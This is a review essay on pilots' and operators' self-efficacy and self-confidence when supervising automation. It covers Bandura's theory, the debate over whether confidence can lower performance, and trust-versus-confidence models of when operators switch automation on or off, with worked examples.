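# Self-efficacy and self-confidence in people who work with automation

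## What self-efficacy means for someone who supervises a machine

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task under particular conditions. An airline pilot holds many such beliefs, including one about flying the aircraft by hand when the autopilot stops. For most of a long flight, the autopilot holds height, speed and course while the pilot watches the instruments. If it disconnects in bad weather, the pilot has seconds to take over an aircraft that they may have flown by hand for only a few minutes that week. The pilot's skill determines whether the takeover goes well, but whether they think they can do it may also affect how soon they step in and how soon they hand the job back.

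In what researchers call supervisory control, a machine performs a task while a person monitors it and steps in when needed. In the NASA report *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, Prinzel (2002) described pilots as passive monitors who interfere only in emergencies. This description fits cruise flight well enough, but it is a little strong for the whole job, since airline pilots still fly take-offs and most landings by hand. It also fits a control-room operator in a chemical plant, or a passport officer who checks the results of face-matching software.

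### What the belief is and what it is not

The psychologist Albert Bandura introduced the term self-efficacy. In *Self-efficacy* (1977), he defined it as "the conviction that one can successfully execute the behavior required" to produce an outcome, and distinguished it from the belief that the behaviour would work. A pilot may know that lowering the nose recovers an aircraft from a stall and still doubt that they could manage it at night with alarms sounding.

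Self-efficacy is easy to confuse with skill, self-esteem and optimism. It is a person's belief about what they can do, which may not match their actual skill. Bandura stated that expectation alone produces nothing if the underlying abilities are missing. Self-esteem is how people feel about themselves. Gosselin and Maddux (2003), in *Self-Efficacy*, illustrate the difference with the example of Maddux, who rates his own basketball ability very low but is rarely troubled by this because he doesn't care about basketball. Optimism is a trait that persists across situations, whereas self-efficacy is specific to a task and its circumstances. Psychologists have built questionnaires to measure general self-efficacy, but according to Gosselin and Maddux these have not predicted behaviour better than questions about the specific domain.

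A supervisor's self-efficacy depends heavily on the circumstances. A pilot can feel sure of holding a steady height on a clear day but not of working out which of two conflicting speed readings is right, though both are part of flying the aircraft. In a footnote to *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, Bandura (1982) wrote that people stop judging their own ability once a task becomes routine, and start again when its demands change. If that holds on a flight deck, a pilot might go months without judging their ability to fly the aircraft, then judge it afresh when the autopilot drops out.

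### Why automation researchers ask for one number

Researchers who study automation (technology that selects data, makes decisions or controls a process) usually use "self-confidence" to mean an operator's rating of their own ability to do the task without the machine. In practice, this is close to task-specific self-efficacy. Prinzel treats the two as the same, writing "self-efficacy, or self-confidence".

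Researchers usually measure an operator's self-confidence with a single question, mostly for practical reasons. They wanted to predict when an operator would switch a machine on, so they needed a confidence rating to compare with a trust rating. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of the available scales, describes the resulting pair of questions, which ask how far the operator trusts the machine to do a task and how confident they are of doing it themselves. Subtracting the confidence rating from the trust rating gives the trust-confidence difference, written T - SC. An operator who gives the machine 8 out of 10 and themselves 6 has a difference of +2, so researchers would predict that this operator uses the machine. A single question also takes little time, so an experimenter can repeat it throughout a session. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence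 in Dynamically Reliable Automation*, for example, participants marked trust and confidence on sliding scales, and the researchers tracked both ratings from block to block alongside performance.

Gosselin and Maddux recommend asking several questions that range from easy conditions to hard ones, because a person who answers one broad question must guess which conditions the researcher has in mind. A pilot who gives a rating of 7 might be thinking of smooth air. Some evidence supports this concern. *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics* (2023) compared single ratings, which participants gave after every trial of an online task, with longer questionnaires. The trust rating correlated weakly with an established trust scale (about 0.2 in size), and the confidence rating did not correlate with the questionnaire on confidence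 in one's decisions. A momentary judgement and a general disposition ought to differ somewhat, so these results don't make the single rating worthless, but they are a reason not to rely on small differences in it.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) also criticizes researchers for often collecting confidence ratings instead of measuring ability, and then treating confidence and trust as unrelated. The two are probably related, because both respond to the same successes and failures at the same task.

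### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation*, a widely used review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and leaves them vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of using the machine or following its advice. Trust and reliance do not always go together. A pilot may trust an automatic system but have no time to engage it, or find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves.

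People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. They contrast this with paper-mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost the benefit of them. The ship's case illustrates what researchers call complacency, which is insufficient checking of a machine that people assume is working properly. A related problem is automation bias, in which a person follows the machine's output in place of their own information or judgement. A passport officer who looks at two plainly different faces and accepts the software's "match" shows automation bias, even if they looked carefully.

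The literature uses "calibration" for two different comparisons. Lee and See use it for the match between a person's trust and the machine's real capability. In the study of self-efficacy, it means how closely a person's confidence matches their own measured performance. A pilot might judge the autopilot accurately but badly misjudge their own performance. The two kinds of calibration may still be connected. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* cites recent research suggesting that people with more self-confidence may adjust their trust more closely to what the machine can do.

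To check confidence in this sense, researchers need to know how well the person performs without the machine. In one dataset reported by Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, 101 people judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Alone they were right about 76% of the time. When they saw a simulated recognition system's decisions before answering, they reached 85%, although the system by itself scored 97.6%. Suppose that one of these people, average in both conditions, put their own ability at 85%. That figure would be accurate for the team but about nine points too high for the person alone, and they might not find out until the system went down.

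### Four combinations of skill and confidence

A supervisor's ability and belief in that ability can each be high or low, which gives four possible positions. Bandura wrote in 1982 that many competent people are "plagued by a sense of inefficacy", while many less competent ones stay calm under threat because they are sure of themselves. The dangers below are those one would expect of a pilot in each position.

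| Skill without the machine | Confidence | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Keeps too much of the work in a busy period; sees little need to practise |
| High | Low | Hesitates to take over, or gives way to a machine that is wrong |
| Low | High | Takes over and makes matters worse; overrules a machine that is right |
| Low | Low | Leans on the machine throughout and has nothing to fall back on when it fails |

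The top row describes the safest pilot, but even that pilot has a weakness. Prinzel gives the example of someone so sure of managing every flight task that they decline to pass any to the automation when the workload climbs. The bottom row shows that accurate self-assessment isn't enough for safety. A pilot who flies badly by hand and knows it will probably ask for help or training sooner than an overconfident colleague would, but the passengers are still in danger if the autopilot fails before the pilot has improved.

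Neither a confidence rating nor a hand-flying test is enough on its own to distinguish these pilots. Able and overconfident pilots both rate themselves highly, and an able pilot who will hesitate can do as well on the test as one who won't. Long use of automation might also move people from one cell of the table to another. Someone who starts out skilled and confident could lose skill but stay confident, lose both, or keep the skill and begin to doubt it, and each change would need a different remedy.

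### Mediators and moderators

Much of the argument about confidence and automation depends on whether confidence is a mediator or a moderator. A mediator is a variable that the cause changes and that in turn changes the outcome. A moderator changes how strong an effect is, without necessarily being changed by the cause.

Take an invented study in which researchers assign pilots at random to a year of mostly automated or mostly manual flying. At the end each pilot rates their confidence from 0 to 10 and then takes a hand-flying test marked out of 100. Two equations describe the results:

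confidence = constant + a × automation

performance = constant + c′ × automation + b × confidence

Here "automation" is 1 for the automated group and 0 for the manual group. Suppose the automated group ends up 2 points less confident (a = −2) and, within each group, each extra point of confidence goes with 3 more marks (b = 3). The indirect effect, the part due to the change in confidence, is a × b = −2 × 3 = −6 marks. If the automated group scores 10 marks lower overall, the remaining −4 is the direct effect, c′, which doesn't involve confidence. Its most obvious possible cause is lost skill.

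If automation does not change confidence, a is zero and so is the indirect effect, however much confidence matters in other ways. If automation raises confidence by one point, the indirect effect becomes +3 and the total effect only −1. A researcher who looked only at test marks would then see almost no harm and miss a real loss of skill.

If confidence is instead a moderator, automated flying might lower scores by 12 marks among pilots who were unsure of themselves at the outset and by 2 among those who were confident, even if nobody's confidence changed. Prinzel reports a result of this form. Thirty people, most of them student pilots, watched gauges for malfunctions that an automatic monitor had missed. Prinzel had divided them by their answers to a self-efficacy questionnaire after checking that the two groups did equally well on an earlier watching task. When the monitor's reliability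 stayed constant, which tends to make people less watchful, the low-confidence group detected failures markedly worse than it did under varying reliability, and worse than the confident group did under either condition. Prinzel therefore calls self-efficacy a moderator. But he sorted people by the confidence they already had and did not change it, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

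Showing that confidence is a mediator takes more evidence. Bandura complained in 1982 that researchers often show that an outside event and a behaviour vary together, then infer the belief linking them without measuring it. He wanted a separate measure of the belief, evidence that the outside event changes that measure, and evidence that the measure varies with the behaviour. For pilots, this means collecting confidence ratings before the flying test, since ratings made afterwards may only reflect how the test went. Researchers then have to show that automation changed the ratings, and that the ratings predict performance among pilots with the same automation exposure and skill.

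It is hard to ensure that the pilots being compared are equally skilled. If a year of automated flying erodes pilots' skill and they notice, their confidence and performance will both fall, even if confidence has no effect on performance. In the invented study, b would still be about 3. Random assignment does not solve this, because the researchers assigned the flying and not the confidence. The best remedy is to change confidence directly while leaving skill unchanged. Bandura cites experiments of roughly this kind, in which people misled into thinking they were stronger or weaker than they were showed correspondingly more or less endurance. Automation researchers do propose mediators. *Scared to Trust?*, a study of automated driving, hypothesizes that depressive symptoms lower trust through anxiety. But a significant a × b from a questionnaire survey is much weaker evidence of mediation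 than an experiment that changes the mediator directly.

### Two traditions and a proposed chain

The ideas above come from two groups of researchers who for some time had little to do with each other. Bandura's work grew out of the treatment of phobias in the 1970s. Therapists were explaining fear in terms of thoughts, yet the treatments that worked best had patients do the thing they feared. Bandura proposed self-efficacy as the link between the two. In his theory, the strongest source of self-efficacy is mastery experience, which is success at a task that a person credits to their own effort and skill.

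The other group were engineers and psychologists in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment. As Prinzel recounts, Sheridan and Ferrell were already worried in 1974 about pilots turning into supervisors. Sheridan suggested soon afterwards that trust might govern how people deal with machines, as it does how they deal with each other, and Bonnie Muir began to study that trust in the 1980s. John Lee and Neville Moray added self-confidence, using a simulated pasteurisation plant where operators chose between automatic and manual control. Moray chaired the committee for Lee's 1992 thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, which the university catalogue files under both social psychology and industrial engineering. Most of what this group took from social psychology was research on trust between people, including couples. Ten years after Lee's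 thesis, Prinzel's study was one of the studies that combined Bandura's questionnaires with automation experiments.

By then Bandura had written something close to a hypothesis about automation, though he was thinking of people who rely on other people rather than on machines. His 1982 article discussed "proxy control", in which someone hands a difficult task to a more capable party. Bandura argued that people who doubt themselves come to depend on the proxy, and that this dependence "further reduces opportunities to build the requisite skills". If the proxy is an autopilot, a similar chain of effects could occur. Automation removes practice, which leads to the loss of learned skills, known as skill decay. The pilot's confidence then changes, which alters their reliance on the autopilot and their monitoring of it, and errors result. If confidence falls, the cycle may repeat, because a doubtful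 pilot leaves the autopilot on for longer and practises less.

This account is plausible, but any step in it could be wrong. Pilots might get enough simulator practice to keep their skill. Their skill might also fade without their noticing, because smooth flights with the autopilot on don't reveal the loss. Their confidence would then hold steady, or might even rise if they credit themselves with the machine's successes. And a change in confidence might not change how much they rely on the autopilot, for instance because the airline's rules determine when they turn it on. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would need to track the same people's practice hours, unaided performance and confidence over time, and record what they did when the machine failed.

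## How self-efficacy forms and whether it improves performance

Predicting how automation will affect a pilot's confidence requires a theory of where confidence comes from. In a 1977 paper, Bandura proposed that people judge what they can do from four kinds of information: their own successes and failures, what they see others do, what others tell them, and the state of their own bodies. He thought the first was the most dependable.

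### Four sources of confidence

Success raises self-efficacy and repeated failure lowers it, especially if the failures come early. A student who botches their first three landings may decide they will never be a pilot, while a captain with thousands of landings will probably attribute bad landings to the wind. Bandura thought an occasional failure could even help if the person later overcame it through effort and so learned that persistence works.

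Some successes raise self-efficacy more than others. People learn nothing new about themselves from succeeding at an easy task. Success at a hard task raises self-efficacy most when it took little effort, because people then put it down to ability. Bandura also expected people who have setbacks but see themselves improving to gain more than people who succeed but have stopped improving. People gain less from a success if they put it down to luck or special outside help. Bandura was thinking of help from therapists, but help from an autopilot is also outside help.

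Watching other people is a weaker source of self-efficacy, since the observer has to infer their own ability from someone else's. In studies that Bandura reviewed, fearful people gained more from watching someone struggle and eventually succeed than from watching an expert succeed easily. They also gained more when the person they watched resembled them. A pilot probably learns little about their own ability from watching an autopilot land.

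People often use encouragement because it takes little effort, but Bandura thought its effects were easy to undo. If a trainer persuades people that they are capable but does nothing to help them succeed, they will probably fail, lose faith in the trainer and end up less confident than before. Encouragement works better alongside practical help, because people then try harder than they would with the help alone.

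People also take a pounding heart as a sign that they can't cope. This is often reasonable, since high arousal usually harms performance. Some researchers tried to use this tendency by giving phobic people false readings that suggested their bodies had stayed calm. Early reports were promising, but better-controlled studies found little or no effect on what people then dared to do.

### From belief to performance, and how to measure the belief

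Bandura proposed that self-efficacy affects performance by influencing which tasks people take on, how much effort they make and how long they keep going when things go badly. It also affects how they handle stress, since people who feel able to cope are less prone to frightening thoughts. A pilot who feels sure of their hand-flying might volunteer to fly an approach manually, work harder at it in gusty air and stay calmer. This assumes that the pilot has the skill and some reason to use it.

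Bandura distinguished three dimensions of self-efficacy. Level, or magnitude, is how difficult a task a person thinks they can do. Strength is how sure they are, and a weak belief is more easily lost after a bad experience than a strong one. Generality is how far the belief extends to other situations. People who overcame a fear of one animal sometimes became bolder with other animals and even in social situations, though the benefit spread most predictably to similar activities.

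To measure level and strength, a researcher lists specific tasks in order of difficulty. The respondent marks the ones they can do and rates their certainty about each from 0 to 100. The psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver, in *Response to Bandura*, a point-by-point defence of his own experiments, describes two of Bandura's scoring rules. Under the older one, the number of "yes" answers gives the level, and the sum of the certainty ratings for those tasks gives the strength. Bandura later recommended averaging across all the items. An invented scale for hand-flying might produce these answers:

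| Task, flown by hand | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Hold height and heading in smooth air by day | Yes, 100 | Yes, 90 |
| Fly a visual approach in light wind | Yes, 100 | Yes, 80 |
| Fly an instrument approach in cloud | Yes, 90 | Yes, 60 |
| Land in a strong crosswind | Yes, 80 | Yes, 50 |
| Take over at night with conflicting speed readings | No, 0 | No, 0 |
| Level (number of "yes" answers) | 4 | 4 |
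| Strength, summed | 370 | 280 |
| Strength, averaged over five tasks | 74 | 56 |

The two pilots have the same level, but B is less confident about the harder tasks. The researcher could measure generality by asking both pilots the same questions about an aircraft type they have never flown.

Vancouver doubts that the ratings measure how strongly people hold their beliefs about their ability. He is highly confident that he would be terrible at professional American football, yet he would score near zero on such a scale. He also found that a few respondents misread the questions. A student who expects an A may give a low rating for getting a C because a C is unlikely, which lowers the average and makes a very confident student look unsure. Clearer wording would probably prevent this misreading, but the first problem is harder to fix because a rating of 50 could come from a pilot who knows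 that they manage half their crosswind landings or from one who has no idea how many they manage.

### The snake experiments

Bandura tested the theory on adults whose severe fear of snakes interfered with their lives. One group received what he called participant modelling, in which a therapist helped them do increasingly frightening things with a boa constrictor. By the end they could hold it in front of their faces and let it crawl in their laps, and they then briefly handled it by themselves. A second group only watched the therapist do these things, for the same length of time, and a third had no treatment.

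Participants rated themselves on 18 tasks before treatment, after treatment, and after a final test of what they would do. In that test they faced a different kind of boa and a corn snake, which looks unlike a boa. The people who had handled the snake had the highest, strongest and most general self-efficacy, followed by those who had only watched and then the untreated group. The groups ranked in the same order on performance.

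Within the two treated groups, people with higher self-efficacy after treatment also completed more tasks in the test. The correlation was .83 for those who had handled the snake and .84 for those who had watched. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Bandura also checked each task separately. What people said they could do matched what they did on 89% of tasks in the first group and 86% in the second. The ordering of the tasks makes such high agreement easier to reach. Someone who predicts that they will complete the first 10 tasks and then completes 12 is wrong about only two out of 18, which is 89% agreement. On tasks that people had not managed before treatment, agreement was lower, at 82% and 79%.

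Bandura found that self-efficacy predicted people's performance better than their past success did, especially with an unfamiliar snake. This suggests that they weren't simply remembering what they had just done and predicting more of the same. Everyone who received participant modelling had completed every task during treatment, but not everyone came out fully confident. Predicting from their past success that they would all complete the final test would be wrong 28% of the time with the boa and 52% with the unfamiliar corn snake. Predictions based on full confidence were wrong 21% and 24% of the time. Bandura found a similar pattern in another treatment, in which people relaxed while imagining snakes until the images no longer frightened them. They still differed widely in self-efficacy afterward, and those differences correlated .74 with how they performed with a real snake.

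It's less clear how much of this carries over to flying. Holding a snake takes nerve but hardly any skill, and Bandura pointed out that all his participants could already make the necessary movements. Where people differ in skill, he expected skill to matter as well. Landing in a crosswind takes skill, so a pilot's confidence should not predict performance nearly as well. The treatments may also have changed something else that affected both confidence and behaviour. Bandura considered this and thought that any such cause would have to be extremely complicated to fit all his results.

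### Confidence and performance at work

The link is much weaker in ordinary jobs. Stajkovic and Luthans (1998), in *Self-Efficacy and Work-Related Performance*, pooled 157 estimates from 114 studies of 21,616 people and found an average correlation of .38 between self-efficacy and performance. Differences in self-efficacy therefore account statistically for about 14% (.38 squared) of the differences in performance, which is respectable for a psychological measure. The estimates varied more than chance would explain, so the link is probably stronger in some kinds of work than in others.

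A correlation of .38 could arise because confidence makes people work better, because good workers notice that they are good, or because experience improves both confidence and performance. In a later meta-analysis, Judge, Jackson, Shaw and colleagues (2007) tried to separate the contribution of self-efficacy from those of personality, intelligence and experience. After they accounted for these factors, self-efficacy added relatively little overall, though it still made a contribution of its own in several types of case.

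Beck and Schmidt (2018) recount in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive* that the positive correlations between self-efficacy and performance had already led researchers to advise managers to raise their employees' self-efficacy. This advice is good only if higher self-efficacy improves performance.

### Can more confidence make people do worse?

In *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and Williams (2001) argued that self-efficacy and performance correlate positively across people because past performance affects self-efficacy. They also predicted that a rise in a person's self-efficacy could worsen their next performance.

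Their reasoning came from control theory, which William Powers had applied to human behaviour. A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with a target and runs the heating until the room reaches it. Powers held that people similarly compare their present state with a goal and make an effort while they perceive a gap. Someone who is very confident may think they are closer to the goal than they are and stop too early, as when a student who feels ready for an exam stops studying too soon.

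To test this, Vancouver's group used the code-breaking game Mastermind, in which the player works out a hidden pattern of colours from a computer's feedback on each guess. The same method works on each game's new pattern, so players can form a view of how good they are. Their views were fairly accurate, as players with higher average self-efficacy also had better average scores, with a correlation of .54. But when the researchers followed each player from game to game, higher self-efficacy tended to precede a worse performance.

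These results can both be true. Suppose a strong player rates their confidence at 7, 8, 7 and 8 before four games and scores 8, 7, 8 and 7. A weak player rates theirs at 3, 4, 3 and 4 and scores 4, 3, 4 and 3. The strong player is higher on both measures, so confidence and scores are positively correlated across players. But each player scores lower in the games they feel more confident about.

Part of a negative result like this can come from arithmetic alone. If a player's scores in two games vary by chance and one is above the player's own average, the other must be below it. Over n games, the expected correlation between any two scores, measured from the player's own average, is −1/(n − 1), or about −.11 for ten games. Confidence usually rises after a good game, so it could seem to lower the next score slightly even if it had no effect. This is one reason to run experiments that change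 confidence directly. In *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance*, Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues (2002) set out to confirm that self-efficacy was the cause and to test their explanation. In the second study, they counted players' logical errors, meaning guesses that ignored feedback the players already had, as a sign that players had not thought the information through.

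Bandura and Locke (2003), in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited*, rejected these findings, citing nine meta-analyses in which self-efficacy was positively related to performance. They also objected to the thermostat model of motivation, because people do more than close gaps between their performance and their goals. A runner who meets a target often sets a harder one, and confident people are more likely to do this, so confidence can create the gap that drives effort. Bandura also regarded Mastermind as a guessing game at which players could not steadily improve.

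The meta-analyses don't settle much, at least where the studies compared different people, because a finding that confident workers outperform doubtful ones is compatible with the results of the Mastermind games. The complaint about the game is stronger, but Vancouver has a reasonable reply. Some people were consistently better than others, which could not happen in a game of pure luck, and his group had excluded any game that a player solved on the first guess. He concedes that people probably could not learn much in such short sessions. The point about goals seems right, though limited, and Vancouver agrees that confident people accept harder goals. When his group assigned players difficult goals, their performance improved.

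*When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context* (Vancouver and Kendall, 2006) examined the question in a setting more like ordinary life. Students reported, generally two days before an exam, what grade they would get if they took it immediately. They planned to study less when they felt better prepared. The evidence for a negative effect on exam results was much less secure. Its p-value, the probability of a result at least that large if there were no real effect, was .046 in the original analysis and .051 when Vancouver repeated it with newer software, on either side of the usual .05 threshold. Vancouver has always described the negative effect on performance as weak.

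Other researchers have also struggled to find that a person performs better when their self-efficacy is higher. In *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance*, Yeo and Neal (2006) gave people repeated practice on an air traffic control task and found that a person's task-specific self-efficacy was negatively related to their performance. *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation* reports one study of classroom exams and another of a computerized learning task. In both, people became more confident after doing well, but this added confidence did not improve their later performance.

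The most useful summary, *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain* (2013), pooled studies that had followed the same people over time. From these, Sitzmann and Yeo concluded that self-efficacy is mainly a product of past performance. Self-efficacy had a correlation of .23 with later performance, but people who practise a task tend to get better and grow more confident, so the two can rise together even if neither affects the other. When Sitzmann and Yeo removed this steady trend, the correlation fell to .06, which was not statistically significant. The correlation between past performance and later self-efficacy fell only from .40 to .30. Depending on the conditions, the correlation of self-efficacy with later performance ranged from −.02 to .33, and that of past performance with later self-efficacy from .18 to .52.

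Removing the trend may also remove some of confidence's effect, since learners may improve steadily partly because confidence keeps them practising. Bandura similarly objects to controlling for past performance, because self-efficacy may have helped produce it. Vancouver accepts this possibility but thinks actual ability is the more likely cause. Still, if confidence had a large effect from one attempt to the next, some of that effect should appear in Sitzmann and Yeo's adjusted figures.

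More recent studies have mostly examined when confidence helps and when it hurts. Beck and Schmidt describe a 2008 experiment by Vancouver and two colleagues in which people used a mouse to click on moving squares. Before each round, participants learned how big the square would be and chose how long to spend on it, up to ten seconds. When the square was small and they felt unsure, they were more likely to skip the round. If they did attempt it, they gave small squares more time than large ones. Low confidence therefore discouraged people from trying but led those who did try to work longer. Small squares are also harder to hit, so part of the extra time was a sensible response to the difficulty.

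Beck and Schmidt argue that cutting effort when one is confident can also be sensible. In their maths test, people were most likely to spend less time on a problem they felt sure of when time was short. Under that pressure, those who spent a moderate amount of time on each problem did best overall. But overconfidence leads people to cut their effort too far. *Finding a Between-Person Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance* (2014) describes a similar trade-off in an experiment that compared different people. Higher self-efficacy reduced motivation and the quality of the work but increased the number of tasks people took on.

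Longer practice does not clearly make self-efficacy improve performance. In a Bangor University thesis, *Exploring the possible negative effects of self-efficacy upon performance*, participants each took 800 golf putts, because earlier experiments might have been too short for mastery experiences to build up. Self-efficacy had a positive effect in only one of the four sessions, and that effect was weak. Cinks and Austers (2021) still presented the two theories as competing accounts with opposite predictions.

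On the whole, the evidence favours Vancouver's view that most of the correlation comes from performance affecting confidence, but it gives only modest support to his claim that confidence does harm. If a pilot's confidence falls as their hand-flying gets worse, the lower confidence is probably more a symptom than a cause. But many of these experiments don't let people choose whether to act. A Mastermind player has to play the next game however they feel about it, whereas a pilot can leave the autopilot on. The experiment with the moving squares did allow people to opt out, and low confidence had an effect in the direction Bandura would expect.

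### When a machine supplies the successes

Bandura's theory has fairly definite implications for people who work with automation, but these are predictions, because his participants had a therapist with them and did not use a machine.

The simplest prediction is that a pilot who mostly watches the automation will have fewer mastery experiences. The flight may go perfectly, but the pilot has not held altitude or flown the approach, so they learn little about whether they could.

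How a successful flight affects a pilot's confidence depends largely on whether the pilot credits their own skill or the autopilot. Bandura expected that the more help people had, the more often they would credit a success to outside causes. He also thought that people can be bold while safeguards are in place and keep all their old doubts about managing without them. A pilot who credits the autopilot might therefore feel quite sure of the next flight but not at all sure of taking over from it.

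But the theory also allows confidence to rise. If the automation corrects a pilot's few inputs without the pilot noticing, the pilot may take credit for a good landing. The landing will also have felt easy, and Bandura held that people take an easy success at a demanding task as evidence of ability. Confidence could then grow from successes to which the pilot contributed very little. Predicting whether it will rise or fall would require knowing how visible the automation's contribution was and how the pilot interpreted it.

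The pilot's history should also matter. Bandura thought that a strong belief in one's ability, built through repeated success, could survive occasional failures. A captain who flew by hand for twenty years before moving to a highly automated aircraft might stay confident for a long time, whether or not their skill lasted. A new pilot who has used the automation from the start has had far fewer successes flying by hand, so one bad manual landing could badly damage their confidence.

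Temporary help need not have this effect. In participant modelling, the therapist gives as much help as the person needs and then withdraws it. *Generalizing change through participant modeling with self-directed mastery* (Bandura, Jeffery and Gajdos) compared people who received only the assisted treatment with people who afterwards handled the feared animal by themselves. Those who had practised alone showed broader improvement. Unlike the therapist's help, an autopilot is usually available throughout a pilot's career, so pilots may have to switch it off to find out what they can do without it.

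## How operators choose between themselves and the machine

A pilot's decision to switch off the autopilot depends partly on how much they trust it. Research on trust in machines began with Bonnie Muir's doctoral work in Toronto. Muir borrowed a theory about couples, in which people first find a partner predictable, then dependable, and finally have faith in how the partner will behave in new situations. Muir expected trust in machines to develop in the same order, but in later experiments with Neville Moray, faith mattered early on and predictability came last. Lee and See connect this result to a written description of the automation's purpose, which gave operators a reason to trust it before they had seen it work.

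According to *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a review published by the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, operators' trust in a machine was mainly an expectation that it would do its job properly. They lost trust at any sign of incompetence, even one that didn't affect the plant's output. When a pump's display performed badly, operators also came to distrust the pump's control system, which was working well, but they didn't come to distrust similar, independent systems.

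Trust alone can't explain the choice, because an operator who distrusts a controller may still leave it on if they expect to do worse themselves. This is why Lee and Moray began asking operators about their self-confidence as well.

### The pasteurisation plant

Operators could run Lee and Moray's simulated plant automatically, manually or with a mix of the two. Gao and Lee (2006) describe a later version of the plant in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*. The operator controls a pump for raw orange juice, a steam pump and a heater, and tries to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it. The simulation includes time lags and feedback loops like those of a real plant, so an adjustment may take a while to have a visible effect.

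Lee's 1992 thesis reports four experiments with the plant. Operators rated their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant manually, and Lee recorded which kind of control they used. In the first experiment, some faults were brief and others continuous. Faults affected trust over several trials, so operators did not lose all their trust at once or regain it as soon as the plant recovered.

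The second experiment tested whether the ratings could explain operators' choices. A model that combined trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three automatic controllers. In the third experiment, the same kind of model worked with different faults, and the individual biases corresponded to operators' general attitudes towards automation. In the fourth, operators looked more often at automation they distrusted, and certain patterns of looking were associated with poor performance.

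Under the T - SC rule, people tended to use automatic control when their trust exceeded their self-confidence, and manual control when it didn't. The percentages overstate how much of the choice comes from T - SC, because the model also includes the operator's bias and how much they used the automation last time. People who used it last time will often use it again, regardless of how they rate their trust and self-confidence.

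### The equation, worked through

Lee and Moray published their equation for this choice in 1994. Williams, Yuh and Jain (2023), in *A Computational Model of Coupled Human Trust and Self-confidence Dynamics*, give it in roughly this form:

automatic(t) = φ × automatic(t − 1) + A₁ × (T − SC)(t) + A₂ × bias + a(t)

Here automatic(t) is the percentage of automatic control in the current trial, and automatic(t − 1) is the percentage in the previous trial. The constant φ sets how strongly present use depends on past use. A₁ weights the difference between trust and self-confidence, and A₂ weights the operator's standing preference for one kind of control. a(t) is random variation.

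Suppose two operators both rate their trust in the automation at 7 out of 10. Operator A rates their own ability at 5 and operator B rates theirs at 9, so T - SC is +2 for A and −2 for B. The coefficients here are invented. φ is 0.5, each point of T - SC adds 5 percentage points, the bias term adds 25 points for both operators, and there is no random variation. Both start at 50%. On the first trial, A moves to 0.5 × 50 + 5 × 2 + 25 = 60% and B moves to 0.5 × 50 − 5 × 2 + 25 = 40%. After the third trial, a fault in the automation cuts both operators' trust to 3.

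| Trial | Trust (both) | A: T - SC | A: automatic control | B: T - SC | B: automatic control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 50.0% | | 50.0% |
| 1 | 7 | +2 | 60.0% | −2 | 40.0% |
| 2 | 7 | +2 | 65.0% | −2 | 35.0% |
| 3 | 7 | +2 | 67.5% | −2 | 32.5% |
| 4 | 3 | −2 | 48.8% | −6 | 11.3% |
| 5 | 3 | −2 | 39.4% | −6 | 0.6% |
| 6 | 3 | −2 | 34.7% | −6 | −4.7% |

The two operators trust the machine equally throughout, so their different use of it comes entirely from their confidence in themselves. The table also shows why past use produces inertia. In trial 4, A has the same T - SC that B had in trial 3, but still uses automatic control 49% of the time, against 33% for B. A was using it more before, and each trial closes only half the gap between A's current use and the 30% where it will eventually settle. If φ were 0.9, each trial would close only a tenth of the gap, and A might go on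 for a long time using a machine they no longer trusted.

By trial 6 the equation gives B a negative percentage, which is impossible. This can happen because the equation is linear, so each one-point change in T - SC changes predicted use by the same amount. Real operators mostly ran the automation for a whole trial or not at all. An S-shaped curve therefore fits their choices better than a straight line. On such a curve, use changes quickly around the point where trust equals confidence and levels off at either end.

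### Why people switch late

The 1994 equation includes inertia but doesn't explain where it comes from. Gao and Lee proposed an explanation using decision field theory, a psychological theory in which people build up a preference over time and act once it becomes strong enough. The operator's preference P is T - SC, and at each step it moves part of the way towards what the operator currently believes:

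P(n) = (1 − s) × P(n − 1) + s × (belief about the machine − belief about oneself) + noise

The constant s sets how quickly trust and confidence respond to new information. Operators who are using the automation keep using it until P drops below −θ, and those working manually continue until P rises above θ.

Gao and Lee used 0.5 for s and about 0.27 for θ. For example, an operator using automatic control might start with a preference of +0.4. After a fault, the operator rates the machine's ability at 0.4 and their own at 0.8, a difference of −0.4. Ignoring the noise, the preference goes from +0.4 to 0, then to −0.2, then to −0.3. It passes −0.27 only at the third step, so the operator keeps the faulty machine on for two steps after concluding that they could do better. When the machine recovers and the difference returns to +0.4, they take three steps to switch back.

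Gao and Lee checked the model against an experiment that Katrina See reported in 2002, in which 24 people ran the pasteurisation plant for 38 four-minute trials over three days. Some heard a continuous sound linked to the plant's state, and the others heard unrelated noise. Faults affected automatic control in some trials and manual control in others, and grew larger over the trials. Gao and Lee simulated 100 operators over 28 of these trials. In the four conditions, the simulation accounted for between 74% and 79% of the variation in how the real operators used the automation.

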